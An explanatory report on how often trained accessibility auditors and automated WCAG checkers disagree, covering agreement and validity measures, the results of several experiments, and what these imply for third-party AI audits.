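# What disagreement among accessibility auditors predicts about third-party AI audits

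## Audits, certificates and how agreement between auditors is measured

In an accessibility audit, an auditor checks a website, app or document against a list of criteria for making it usable by disabled people, and decides which criteria each page meets. The usual list is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The first version came out in 1999 and a rewritten one, WCAG 2.0, in December 2008. According to *Evaluating Conformance to WCAG 2.0*, by Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues, one aim of the rewrite was testability, meaning that practitioners should agree on how to judge whether a site conforms. Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper nonetheless found in *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (2012) that trained auditors often disagree.

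In a third-party AI audit, likewise, a body independent of the maker assesses an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such audits should verify leading developers' safety and security claims and should draw on non-public information. How often two AI auditors would reach the same conclusion is largely unknown, because finding out requires several auditors to examine the same thing without consulting each other. This is easy to arrange for web pages. For *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (2016), Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues put stored copies of web pages on a server and had 20 students rate them. AI developers that let an outside assessor in usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Standards for AI audits are new, and a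 finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so a second team would seldom examine the same system as the first. Accessibility researchers, by contrast, have had a fixed public list of criteria since 2008, which W3C asserted were testable. *Validity and reliability of web accessibility guidelines* (Brajnik, 2009) pointed out that no scientific evidence supported this assertion and reported an experiment to test it.

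### What the auditor rates

W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* sets out the three layers of WCAG. The top layer has four principles, which require content to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Under the principles are 13 guidelines, and each guideline has success criteria, which are the only part an auditor rates. Each criterion has a level, A, AA or AAA, with A the most basic. WCAG 2.0 had 61 criteria, 25 at level A and 13 at AA. Version 2.1 added 17 in 2018, and version 2.2 added nine and retired one in 2023, which leaves 86.

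To conform at level AA, a whole page has to meet every A and AA criterion, so a single failure anywhere on it means it does not conform. In its guidance, *determine conformance*, the UK Department for Education gives the example of a page containing a frame with an inaccessible data report. The page does not conform, even if everything outside the frame is accessible. When several pages make up one process, such as a purchase, all of them have to conform.

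W3C words each criterion as a statement that is either true or false of a page. A criterion counts as satisfied if the page has none of the content it covers, such as video. In the experiments on agreement, however, auditors usually rate each criterion "pass", "fail" or "not applicable". If one auditor rates the video criterion "pass" and another rates it "not applicable" on a page without video, their ratings count as a disagreement, even though both found no violation.

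Auditors of a whole site make several decisions before they rate anything. The draft evaluation methodology WCAG-EM 2.0 (W3C, 2026) divides an audit into five steps: define the scope, explore the product, select a sample of pages, evaluate the sample, and report. In the first step, the auditor and client agree on which browsers and assistive technologies, such as screen readers (which read pages aloud), the site has to work with. The auditor later picks a structured set of pages and adds a tenth as many random ones, so a set of 80 gets eight more. If the random pages contain new kinds of content or produce new findings, the auditor has to enlarge the structured set. Auditors may also use their own test procedures instead of W3C's documented techniques.

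Two competent auditors can choose different pages to sample. The classroom experiments of Alonso and colleagues and of Brajnik and colleagues mostly removed that source of disagreement by assigning the pages in advance, so their figures reflect how auditors rated the criteria and exclude any disagreement that sampling would add. Sampling also limits what an audit can show, because unsampled pages may contain errors. W3C therefore does not accept a conformance claim for an entire website based on a sample alone.

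Many people rely on an audit's outcome without being able to check it. W3C wrote the criteria for use in purchasing, regulation and contracts as well as in design. Most organisations covered by the European Accessibility Act work with WCAG and EN 301 549, a European standard that currently incorporates WCAG 2.1. In the United States, the federal accessibility deadline is April 26, 2027 for state and local governments with populations of at least 50,000, and April 26, 2028 for smaller ones (Nordqvist, *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*, 2026). Those dates include an extension (National Association of Counties, *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements*, 2026). The rule covers content and apps that governments obtain through vendor contracts, so the duty passes to software suppliers. Vendors commonly respond with an Accessibility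 Conformance Report, a declaration about their own product on a standard template, and buyers who don't commission an audit have only that declaration to rely on.

### One criterion, from wording to rating

Success criterion 1.1.1, at level A, requires images and other non-text content to have "a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose", except in six listed situations. For an image, the alternative is typically a short phrase in the page's code that a screen reader reads aloud in place of the picture.

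An auditor checking a photograph must first decide whether any of the exceptions applies, and the one for decoration comes up very often. If the photograph is pure decoration, the page's code must let assistive technology skip it, and a label such as "image" is a failure. If the photograph carries information, leaving out the text alternative is a failure. An empty label is therefore right or wrong depending on what the auditor thinks the photograph is for.

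Software can check whether a text alternative exists and catch some obvious errors, such as a file name in place of a description. It is harder to judge whether the text serves "the equivalent purpose". W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of an airline's logo with the text "red, white, and blue bird". The description is accurate, but it should still fail because the logo is there to identify American Airlines. Similarly, a paper clip icon that marks an attached file should have the text "attachment".

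The right text alternative for an image can also depend on where the image appears. In W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, a picture of the world that links to a travel site's foreign section has the alternative "International Travel", and on a university's site the same picture has "International Campuses". For a photograph of two leaders shaking hands, one sentence naming them is enough in a news story, but on a site about the nuances of diplomacy, W3C's example adds a second text describing the room, the leaders' expressions and the other people present. The criterion's wording sets no threshold for how much detail is enough. If the diplomacy site supplied only the sentence with the names, one auditor could pass it because it identifies the event, and another could fail it because it omits the expressions, which were the reason for showing the picture.

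Finally, the auditor combines many judgements into one rating. A page may have sixty images, and one bad text alternative fails the criterion for the whole page. The auditor needs to find only one clear failure, and disputes over borderline images then do not affect the rating. This may explain why criterion 1.1.1, despite all the judgement it involves, was among the quarter of criteria that students rated most accurately in the experiment by Brajnik and colleagues. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it would not apply to a page with three carefully labelled images.

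### What a certificate certifies

A product is certified when an independent body formally states that it meets a standard, for example that a website meets WCAG at level AA. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards-setting, commissioned a study of whether certification schemes affect actual conformance. The study, *Certification or conformance* (2012), selected 100 websites that claimed conformance, either voluntarily or through certification.

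Auditors themselves can be certified. The International Association of Accessibility Professionals, for example, certifies people who work in the field. Its certificate is evidence of what someone knew when they qualified, and has no bearing on whether a particular site conforms. Accreditation is one level higher, where an authority recognises that a certifying or inspecting body is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a body that could revoke accreditation.

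An accredited body with certified auditors may certify a website that has been audited only once. These credentials may well make auditors more likely to agree, but testing this requires measuring agreement, which in turn requires some definitions.

### Measuring agreement

Reliability is the extent to which independent auditors of the same thing reach the same results. Validity is the extent to which their results are correct, or in Brajnik's words, how well they identify "all and only the true problems". Low reliability limits validity. If a criterion has one correct rating, at least one auditor is wrong whenever two differ, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. High reliability doesn't guarantee high validity, because auditors can all make the same mistake.

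The simplest measure of reliability is any-two agreement. For two auditors:

A₂ = criteria rated alike ÷ criteria rated by both

With more auditors, researchers compute A₂ for every possible pair and take the mean. Twenty auditors of one page form 190 pairs.

Max-agreement looks at one criterion at a time:

MA = auditors who chose the most common rating ÷ all auditors

Max-agreement has a minimum of 1/2 with two possible ratings and 1/3 with three, so 40% on a three-way rating is close to the worst possible result.

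Max-agreement and any-two agreement give quite different numbers for the same data. Suppose 80% of auditors rate a criterion "pass" and 20% rate it "fail". Max-agreement is 80%. Two auditors drawn at random from a large pool both say "pass" with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and both say "fail" with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. The 68% figure applies to a client who hires one auditor and later a second to check. W3C has used 80% agreement to decide whether people can test something reliably, but about one pair of auditors in three would disagree on a criterion that just reaches that level. The same arithmetic explains most of the gap between the 72% max-agreement and 54% any-two agreement that Brajnik and colleagues quote for novices in the 2012 experiment.

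Some agreement would occur even if auditors rated at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between two auditors and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each rating, the share of criteria the first auditor gave that rating is multiplied by the second auditor's share, and pₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

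If pass, fail and not applicable are equally common, pₑ is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. An any-two agreement of 54% then gives a kappa of (0.54 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.31, which is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Equal shares are a realistic assumption because the students in the 2016 experiment gave 308 passes, 297 fails and 300 not-applicable ratings.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of passes and fails. If two auditors each pass 90% of criteria and fail the rest, they would agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²), and an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44. A kappa from mostly good websites is therefore hard to compare with one from mostly bad websites, and kappa is best read alongside the raw agreement.

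### Measuring correctness

Measures of validity require a list of the criteria that a page truly violates, called TV. FV is the set of criteria that an auditor rated as failed. The overlap, TV ∩ FV, contains the real violations that the auditor found.

Correctness: C = |TV ∩ FV| ÷ |FV|

Sensitivity: S = |TV ∩ FV| ÷ |TV|

F-measure: F = 2CS ÷ (C + S)

Correctness falls when an auditor reports false fails, which are criteria rated as failed that the page meets. Sensitivity falls when the auditor misses violations. Suppose a page violates eight criteria, and an auditor reports ten failures, of which six are real. Correctness is 6/10, sensitivity is 6/8, and the F-measure is 0.67. Judging an auditor takes both measures, because someone who failed all 38 A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.0 on this page would have a sensitivity of 100% but a correctness of 21% and an F-measure of 0.35. Studies also report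 accuracy, the share of all ratings that are right, including passes and ratings of "not applicable".

The answers treated as correct usually come from other auditors. For the 2016 experiment, Brajnik and colleagues reused ratings from 25 experienced evaluators and took the most common rating of each criterion on each page as correct. When ratings tied for most common, they accepted all the tied ratings.

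This is practical, but it hides how much the experts disagreed. With three possible ratings, the most common one may not have a majority. If 25 experts split nine, eight and eight, the rating chosen by nine is treated as correct, just as a unanimous rating would be. Accepting ties makes accuracy look better on the criteria where the experts were most divided. If the researchers then score the experts against their own most common ratings, each expert has helped set the answers used to score them, which the students in 2016 had not.

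The bias that matters most for audits concerns violations that are hard to spot. In that experiment, some students overlooked a small form for entering an email address. If most experts also overlook such a form, the scoring counts a correct report of the failure as a false fail and counts the ratings of everyone who missed it as correct. The group's measured sensitivity is then too high, because the list of true violations omits the hidden one.

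Even a complete and correct list of a page's violations would measure only conformance. W3C's *Research Note on Web Accessibility Metrics* (2012) distinguishes conformance from accessibility in use. It gives the example of a picture without a text alternative, which violates the guidelines but may not hinder someone who only wants to buy a product on that page. Conversely, Brajnik and colleagues report a 2012 finding by Power and colleagues that WCAG 2.0's criteria covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered.

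Alonso and colleagues instead compared their students' ratings with those of the course's instructors. One careful reading can then overrule a mistaken majority, but every judgement of who was right depends on the instructors having read the page and the criterion correctly.

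## How often trained accessibility auditors disagree

W3C's 80% threshold for reliable testing applies to "knowledgeable human evaluators". Between 2009 and 2012, two groups of researchers tested whether trained people agree that often. Agreement fell below the threshold on many criteria, even among experienced auditors.

### Beginners

In the earliest of these experiments, which Brajnik published in 2009, 35 young web developers with some accessibility training rated two web pages against 42 checkpoints (WCAG 1.0's word for its requirements), 21 from each version of the guidelines. According to an online summary of Brajnik's results, max-agreement ranged from 36% on the worst checkpoint, an almost even split, to 94% on the best, and no checkpoint was definitely above 80%. The developers gave the correct answer, as judged by an independent expert, 57% to 61% of the time.

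In *On the testability of WCAG 2.0 for beginners* (2010), Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues had students on an intensive accessibility course in Madrid rate a single page against the 25 level A criteria. At least 80% of the students agreed on only eight criteria. According to a summary of the paper, there were 17 students, so reaching 80% took 14 identical ratings. The summary also says they chose from five ratings, including "partial" and "unknown", which gave them more ways to differ than pass, fail and not applicable would have.

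When the two instructors of Alonso and colleagues' course separately rated the page for the students' answer key, they initially agreed on only 13 of the 25 criteria. The course took place in March 2009, three months after W3C published WCAG 2.0, so the instructors, like their students, had little practice with the new criteria.

### Experts and novices on the same pages

For the 2012 experiment, Brajnik and colleagues recruited 25 experienced evaluators and 27 trained novices. The auditors independently rated pages against all 61 criteria of WCAG 2.0. The four test pages were a Facebook group for fans of *The Godfather*, the film's IMDB page, Bloomberg's home page and a page of biotechnology articles from Scientific American. Brajnik and colleagues found that 80% agreement "almost never occurred" among the experienced auditors, whose average agreement was 70–75%.

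According to an online summary of the Brajnik and colleagues paper, five of the 61 criteria reached 80% agreement on every page and nine reached it on none. The other 47 therefore reached it on some pages but not others, so whether most criteria can be tested reliably depends on the page. For example, a criterion about video is easy to judge on a page with no video. Some of the variation between pages will also be due to chance, because the groups were small.

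The earlier *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper, 2010) looks more favourable at first. It reported that about half of the criteria fell short of 80%, which implies that the other half reached it. That experiment had 22 experts, 27 non-experts and four pages. The 2012 paper used the same pages and the same number of non-experts, so it probably extends the same data, and the two shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

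The two papers differ on whether experience improves agreement. Non-experts' agreement was 6% lower than experts' in the 2010 paper, but the two groups agreed equally often in the 2012 paper. *The expertise effect on web accessibility evaluation methods* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2011) reports a third experiment, which used a different method in which auditors look for barriers that particular groups of users would meet. Reliability was lower with non-experts in that experiment. Experience may therefore help a little, but it did not bring average agreement up to W3C's threshold in any of the WCAG 2.0 results.

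Small groups inflate max-agreement by chance and make the 80% test stricter. In 2012 each novice rated one page, so each page had only six to eight novice raters. If six people picked pass, fail or not applicable at random, the most common rating would still get 54% of the votes on average, and with eight people it would get 51%. The novices' max-agreement of 72% is therefore about 20 points above chance, though it is about twice as far above the theoretical minimum of one third. On the 80% test, six auditors pass only if at least five agree (83%), and seven pass only if at least six agree (86%).

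### What experience changed

Experience had a clearer effect on correctness. Brajnik and colleagues put the experienced auditors' error rate in 2012 at around 29%, and the novices' validity was 6–13% lower than the experienced group's. Experience helped most in avoiding false fails, where the experienced auditors did 19% better. In their 2010 figures, 20% of the violations experts reported were false, compared with 42% for non-experts. Experts missed 32% of the true violations, and non-experts missed 49%.

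The error rate for experienced auditors adds little to their agreement figure, because their own most common ratings served as the correct answers. Agreement of 71% and an error rate of 29% would describe the same ratings in two ways.

The novices' accuracy is more informative because other people supplied the correct answers. If the novices' most common rating had always matched the experts', about 72% of the novices' ratings would have been correct. Only 66% were, so on some criteria the novices' most common rating was one that most experts rejected. The gap was wider among the 20 students in Brajnik and colleagues' 2016 study, who had a max-agreement of 79% and an accuracy of 59% when working alone. However, only two of them rated the Bloomberg page, and max-agreement cannot fall below 50% with two raters.

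The novices could agree with each other as often as the experts did and still be wrong more often, because they had attended the same lectures and could have picked up the same misunderstandings. A client who hired two of them to check each other would catch careless slips but might miss a mistake both had learned.

### Where auditors agreed and where they split

The 2016 paper has the most detailed ratings for individual criteria. All 20 students rated their page as failing criterion 1.1.1, which covers text alternatives, and as passing 2.4.2, which requires a page title that describes the content. Nineteen rated the criterion on captions for live video "not applicable", and 19 gave the same rating for the criterion on preventing errors in legal and financial transactions. The experts' most common rating matched the students' on all four criteria.

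The students needed little judgement to apply these criteria. They could easily see whether a page had a title, or that a news page had no live video. For 1.1.1, they evidently met pages with obvious failures. Less obvious cases produced disagreement in an informal test that Fischer (2016) described on a W3C mailing list. Fischer showed a picture of President Clinton with a range of text alternatives to members of a W3C task force who were helping to develop W3C's evaluation methodology, and asked them to pass or fail each alternative. They agreed on the clear cases, but there was "no agreement at all" on many alternatives that were too terse, too wordy, partly incorrect or misspelt.

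At the other end, the 2016 students split 21 to 19 between "fail" and "pass" on 2.4.7, which requires that keyboard users can see which element they have selected. They split 9 to 11 on 2.4.4, which requires that a link's purpose is clear from its text and context. These totals combine three pages, so some of the split could reflect real differences between the pages. Those differences can't fully explain the split on 2.4.7, because only 14 of the 40 ratings matched the experts' answer for the page being rated.

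The troublesome criteria vary from one experiment to the next. According to summaries of the 2009 and 2010 papers, the criterion on instructions that rely on shape or position was one of the least reliable in 2009, and the criterion on the use of colour was unreliable among experts in 2010. Brajnik and colleagues' experts agreed consistently on whether a page declares its language correctly, but the 2016 students gave 13 fails, four "not applicable" ratings and three passes on the same requirement. A few criteria do recur. Both the Madrid students and the developers in the 2009 experiment had trouble with link purpose and with 2.2.2, the criterion on moving content, which was also the least accurately rated in 2016.

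### Why auditors reached different ratings

The students in the 2016 experiment gave a brief reason for each rating. Brajnik and colleagues used these reasons to explain why accuracy was low on six criteria. Some totals below exceed 20 because a student could rate a criterion more than once if it applied in several places.

| Criterion | Fail | Not applicable | Pass | Matched the experts | What the comments revealed |
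|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide | 3 | 16 | 1 | 1 of 20 | Students were unsure whether banner advertisements count |
| 3.2.3 Consistent Navigation | 0 | 15 | 5 | 5 of 20 | Some looked only at the assigned page, others at nearby pages |
| 2.4.7 Focus Visible | 21 | 0 | 19 | 14 of 40 | Browsers highlight the selected element differently |
| 1.4.4 Resize Text | 9 | 0 | 27 | 16 of 36 | Students disputed whether the page was responsive, and their browsers zoomed text differently |
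| 1.4.5 Images of Text | 9 | 1 | 20 | 15 of 30 | Some judged the page's styling code, others its icons |
| 3.3.1 Error Identification | 8 | 12 | 0 | 2 of 20 | Some overlooked a small form |

Unclear scope explains the first two rows. Criterion 2.2.2 requires that users can pause or hide content that moves by itself. The students did not know whether to include animated advertisements, because outside companies usually supply them. Criterion 3.2.3 requires menus that recur across a site to keep the same order, which nobody can judge from one page. Students who took the assignment literally chose "not applicable". Others opened neighbouring pages and noticed that some menu items changed order. That sounds like a violation, but nobody recorded a fail. The experts had recorded a pass, so only the five passes matched their verdict.

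For 2.4.7, the students tested under different conditions. When a keyboard user moves to a link, the browser draws its own outline around it unless the page overrides this, and the outline is easier to see in some browsers than in others. Two students could therefore look at the same stored page, interpret the criterion the same way and report different results. Text zooming caused a similar problem for 1.4.4.

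The wording of a criterion can also leave room for interpretation. The students disagreed about how far a layout must adapt to count as responsive under 1.4.4, and about what harm follows if it doesn't. Some students failed the page on 1.4.5, which restricts pictures of text, because film icons contained words. Others misread the requirement and failed the page because styling code was embedded in its HTML. The students' comments also showed confusion between sufficient and necessary techniques. W3C publishes techniques that are sufficient to meet a criterion, but a page can also meet it in other ways. A student who thinks a technique is compulsory will wrongly fail such a page.

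The remaining explanation is oversight. Students who missed the small email form would have found nothing on the page to which 3.3.1, on identifying input errors, applied. But oversight explains only some of the ratings in that row. Only two of the 20 ratings matched the experts', so at least six of the eight fails were also wrong by the experts' standard, and those students had presumably seen a form. Alonso and colleagues likewise listed insufficient effort among the causes of unreliable ratings in Madrid, along with trouble understanding the criteria and lack of technical knowledge.

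Auditors can prevent some of these disagreements by agreeing on browsers and scope beforehand, as in W3C's evaluation methodology. That would have settled the questions about zooming and nearby pages, but it would not have stopped an auditor from overlooking a form or misreading a criterion.

All these comments came from novices. Experts may disagree for other reasons, and Brajnik and colleagues left open why experts fall short of 80%. Fischer's test suggests that the main difficulty for experts may be deciding whether borderline content passes.

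### Disagreements that do not affect conformance

Some disagreements make no difference to whether a page conforms. On 1.4.2, which requires a way to stop sound that plays automatically, all 26 of the 2016 ratings were "not applicable", but only 17 matched the experts' ratings. The most likely explanation is that most experts rated the criterion "pass" on at least one page because the page played no sound. If so, neither group found a violation.

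Brajnik and colleagues also report how often the students' ratings were right about whether a violation existed, after removing repeated ratings of the same criterion. Of 612 ratings, 120 correctly reported a violation and 357 correctly reported none, whether as "pass" or as "not applicable". By this measure, 78% of the ratings were correct, compared with 59% when the students also had to choose correctly between those two labels. The two percentages come from slightly different sets of ratings, but the large gap suggests that the published accuracy figures overstate how often auditors are wrong about violations.

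The other 22% are still mistakes that matter. They consist of 93 false fails and 42 missed violations, so these students reported nonexistent problems about twice as often as they missed real ones.

### Difficulty is a poor warning sign

If auditors could tell which of their ratings were doubtful, a client could pay for a second opinion on those alone. In the 2009 experiment, the developers scored how hard it was to decide whether each checkpoint applied and how hard it was to decide the outcome. According to the summary of Brajnik's paper, the two scores were correlated with each other but only weakly related to agreement. Agreement was surprisingly low on some checkpoints that looked unambiguous, such as the one on text equivalents for images, and higher than expected on some that sounded subjective.

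The 2016 students were overconfident in much the same way. When asked whether a criterion was difficult to evaluate, they averaged about −1 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant full agreement. They got roughly four ratings in ten wrong, and Brajnik and colleagues found no significant difference in reported difficulty between right and wrong ratings. A student who has overlooked a form or misread a criterion has no reason to find the decision hard.

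### The evaluator effect in usability testing

Usability researchers had met this problem earlier, and they call it the evaluator effect. Evaluators who work under similar conditions identify substantially different sets of problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen called this "a chilling fact about usability evaluation methods" in the title of a 2001 paper. In a 2002 study that Brajnik and colleagues cite, 11 usability experts inspected a website individually and then discussed their findings. The issues they had identified overlapped by only 9% on average, yet the experts believed they agreed.

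The 9% overlap among usability evaluators and the 70–75% agreement among accessibility auditors measure different things. A usability evaluator writes an open list of problems, and the overlap ignores everything that two evaluators both considered fine. Accessibility auditors fill in a fixed list, and every criterion that both pass counts as agreement. Suppose two auditors rate 38 criteria and each fails ten, with five in common. If they also give matching ratings to the 23 criteria that neither failed, they agree on 28 of 38 criteria, or 74%. But only five of the 15 violations they reported between them, or 33%, appear in both reports, and that figure would matter more to someone who has to repair the website.

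Researchers have blamed the evaluator effect partly on vague procedures and unclear criteria for what counts as a usability problem. WCAG was supposed to remove the second cause by spelling out the requirements. A fixed list has an advantage over an open-ended inspection because both auditors consider the same questions. But they still have to find the relevant content and judge it, and the comments from 2016 show that they differed at both steps.

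### How far the results carry over to real audits

The WCAG 2.0 experiments by Brajnik and colleagues used four pages, and the 2016 students rated three of them. Reusing pages makes the results easier to compare but adds no evidence about other kinds of page. The researchers chose relatively complex pages, and Brajnik and colleagues limit their conclusion about the 80% target to "pages similar to the ones used in this experiment". Auditors would probably agree more on a plain text page with few controls.

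The criteria have changed too. W3C has added 26 since WCAG 2.0, and none of these experiments tested them. It has retired one, 4.1.1 on correctly formed code, which was among the ten that the 2016 students had rated most accurately. Websites now rely more on content that changes as the user interacts with it, so two auditors may see different states of the same page. The experiments used stored copies or single pages, so they could not measure how much disagreement this would add.

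Who took part may also have affected the results. According to a summary of the 2010 paper, some invited experts refused to participate because they considered certain criteria too subjective to evaluate reliably. If the remaining experts had more faith in the criteria, they may also have interpreted them more consistently than the profession as a whole does. The novices were students, although Brajnik and colleagues argue that many people who evaluate websites in practice are no more experienced.

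The researchers' most emphasized limitation is that auditors could not discuss their ratings. Commenting on the 2012 results, Brajnik and colleagues wrote that missing the 80% target was not the "deal breaker" it might seem, since auditors still agreed at about the 70% mark, and that a round-table discussion might raise agreement. They had no evidence either way at the time, and ran their 2016 experiment with pairs of students partly to get some. Still, testing auditors alone is the right way to estimate what happens when a client commissions one audit and a regulator later commissions another, because those two auditors would not normally talk to each other.

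### Studies since 2020

Few studies from 2020 to 2026 measure how often human auditors agree. Much recent research tests whether AI can do the auditing, and tends to use one set of expert judgements as the standard. Van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*, mention variability across raters as a known problem, then score a language model against earlier manual audits of two university web pages. Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025), in *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*, avoided part of this problem by editing scholarly PDFs to pass or fail particular criteria, then having experts check the labels. They still caution that applying the guidelines to PDFs often involves "subjective interpretation".

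It is hard to identify a tool's errors by comparing its findings with a single audit. Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, took 78 violations from expert reports on 11 scholarly platforms and assumed that another 172 combinations of page and criterion were free of violations because the reports mentioned none. As they point out, a report may omit a violation because the auditor sampled other pages or saw the page in a different state. Their AI agents found 67 of the 78 reported violations, but 44% of what the agents flagged was absent from the reports. Some of these extra findings are surely the agents' errors, and some may be violations that the auditors missed. A second independent audit of the same pages would help to separate the two.

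*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports much higher agreement on a much narrower task. Two of its authors independently classified 300 elements from app and web interfaces, such as buttons and images, by whether each had a text label, lacked one or did not need one. They agreed on 93.3% of the elements, with a kappa of 0.91. The 2016 students' any-two agreement of 67% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. The two coders answered one question about one element at a time, and as co-authors they presumably shared an understanding of the categories. They did not have to judge the quality of a label or combine sixty images into one rating. Of their 20 disagreements, 11 were over whether an element without a label needed one, the same decision about decoration that an auditor makes under criterion 1.1.1.

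## How automated checkers disagree with each other and with people

Two people who run the same automated checker on the same page code get the same results, while two people who audit the page themselves do not. But different checkers report very different problems on the same page, and those that work from fixed rules have found at best about half of a page's known problems.

### What a checker can decide

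A rule-based checker loads a page, reads its code and applies a list of rules, each of which looks for one pattern, such as an image without a text alternative or text that is too close in colour to its background. *The Transparency of Automatic Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools*, by Manca, Palumbo and colleagues, lists the five labels W3C recommends for the results: passed, failed, cannot tell (meaning that a person has to look), inapplicable and untested.

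Suppose a museum's website shows a photograph of the ramp at its entrance. If the photograph has no text alternative, the checker reports a fail. If the text alternative is "staircase", the checker reports a pass or, if its makers were cautious, "cannot tell". The checker doesn't compare the text with the picture, so it cannot report that the text is wrong.

Empty labels, which are right only for decorative images, cause similar trouble. Mishra and colleagues describe an example from the home page of OpenStax, a textbook publisher. A rule-based check of the images found no violations, but an AI agent then judged that some images with empty labels carried information. Expert auditors had also failed the page on criterion 1.1.1, though not necessarily because of the same images.

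Adding rules to a checker helps only up to a point. Groves, who made the checker Tenon, wrote that Tenon had 25 tests for criterion 1.1.1 but would never be able to "fully judge conformance" with that criterion, because the tests cannot determine what an image was meant to convey.

A rule-based checker is perfectly reliable in the sense that it always gives the same result for the same code, but it also repeats its mistakes. If it passes "staircase" today, it will pass it on every later scan, so a hundred clean scans of unchanged code are no better evidence than one.

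### Comparisons of rule-based checkers

Vigo, Brown and Conway compared six checkers with human experts in *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (2013). According to an online summary, three experts independently assessed nine pages from three Australian websites and settled their differences by majority, with advice from a legally blind expert user. The experts identified 650 violations.

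Vigo and colleagues measured the coverage, completeness and correctness of automated checkers. Coverage is the share of success criteria on which a checker reports anything, and it ranged from 23% to 50%. Completeness is the share of actual violations that a checker finds (its sensitivity), and it ranged from 14% to 38%. Correctness is the share of a checker's reports that are correct. It was 71% for TAW, the most complete checker, and 96% for a checker made by Deque, which found 28% of violations.

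In *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*, Groves criticised the study and objected to research using checkers that are outdated or cannot read the page as the browser renders it. Groves sold a competing product, but the objection is reasonable because many sites use scripts to add content after the page loads, and a checker that reads only the original code will miss it.

The UK Government Digital Service (GDS) didn't need expert ratings because it planted the barriers itself. Its accessibility team built what it called the world's least accessible web page, with problems such as missing or wrong text alternatives for images, blank links and flashing content without a warning. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) reported that all ten checkers missed the same 42 of the 143 barriers. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*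 (2018) covered 13 checkers and 142 barriers. The best checker, SortSite, found 40% of them and the worst, the Nu Html Checker, found 13%.

The ranking changes if prompts for a human check also count as detections. A checker called FAE detected 28% of the barriers outright but 50% with prompts included, while SortSite stayed at 40%. GDS did not score false alarms, so reporting problems that weren't there did not lower a checker's score.

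Kelsey-Adkins and Thompson (2022), in *Inter-rater Reliability of Command-Line Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools*, treated the checkers as raters and studied how well they agreed, as Brajnik and colleagues had done with people. Pool (2023), in *Accessibility Metatesting*, ran nine checkers on 121 pages of interest to the US health company CVS Health. The most prolific checker reported about eight times as many problems as the least prolific, but it did not make the others redundant, because in every pair, each checker found more instances of some issues than the other did. Pool sorted the checkers' tests into 245 kinds of issue, and 112 of these were each reported by only one checker.

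The lowest detection rates come from *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility*, by the accessibility company Equal Entry. In 2023, the company built a 31-page shopping site and planted 104 defects in it, with at least one for each of 47 success criteria. Six checkers each found between 4 and 11 of the defects. Evinced, which also sells a checker, paid for the test, and the two companies agreed to leave Evinced's products out. Equal Entry did not reveal which checker got which score, because most of the checkers' terms of use forbid published benchmarks. Buyers may therefore be unable to find out how the checkers compare.

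These percentages depend heavily on the test material. The checker axe found 29% of the barriers on the GDS page but at most 10.6% of Equal Entry's defects. Equal Entry spread its defects over nearly all the A and AA criteria, including many for which checkers have no rules. As a reader commented under Equal Entry's article, you can create a violation of criterion 1.1.1 that every checker catches, or one that they all miss. A figure such as "finds 40% of problems" therefore means little without a description of the problems.

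### Coverage, interpretation and false alarms

The most obvious reason two checkers disagree is that only one has a rule for the problem. That probably explains many of the 112 issues that only one of Pool's checkers reported. Estimates of coverage vary with what counts as covering a criterion. The best checker covered half of the criteria by Vigo and colleagues' definition, but *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which widely used checkers together covered only a sixth. Tenon's 25 tests for criterion 1.1.1 would count as coverage under a loose definition, but not under one that requires a checker to judge fully whether a page meets the criterion.

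Checkers can also test the same requirement differently. Eight of Pool's nine checkers reported links with no name for a screen reader to read out, but WAVE reported 240 and the Nu Html Checker reported two. HTML CodeSniffer reported 108 badly titled frames, while no other checker reported more than 27. Tomczyk, who develops the checker ASLint, commented on the GDS blog that every tool tests the same rule in "very different ways", some superficially and some in detail. W3C has since published shared test rules to make the tools more consistent.

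Some of the difference comes from false alarms. Pool accepted every report as correct, so it is unclear how many of the 240 links WAVE flagged actually lacked a name. Equal Entry did check for false alarms, and four of the six checkers it tested raised more of them than they found defects. One checker found 11 defects and raised two false alarms, while another found four defects and raised 474. A client who judged the checkers by the number of issues reported would have preferred the one with 478 reports to the one with 13.

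Makers of checkers have to balance missed violations against false alarms. Fiers, who helped lead W3C's work on test rules, explained in another comment on the GDS blog that the right balance depends on the user. An expert can quickly dismiss a false alarm, so a checker for experts can raise more of them. A checker that runs unattended should raise very few, and it will miss more violations as a result.

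Running several checkers reduces the gaps in coverage but doesn't eliminate false alarms. Vigo and colleagues calculated that using the best checker for each criterion would raise completeness from 38% to 55%. Zhong and colleagues picked the combination of rules from 11 checkers that worked best on a set of difficult test cases. It found only 34% of the violations, and 30% of its reports were false.

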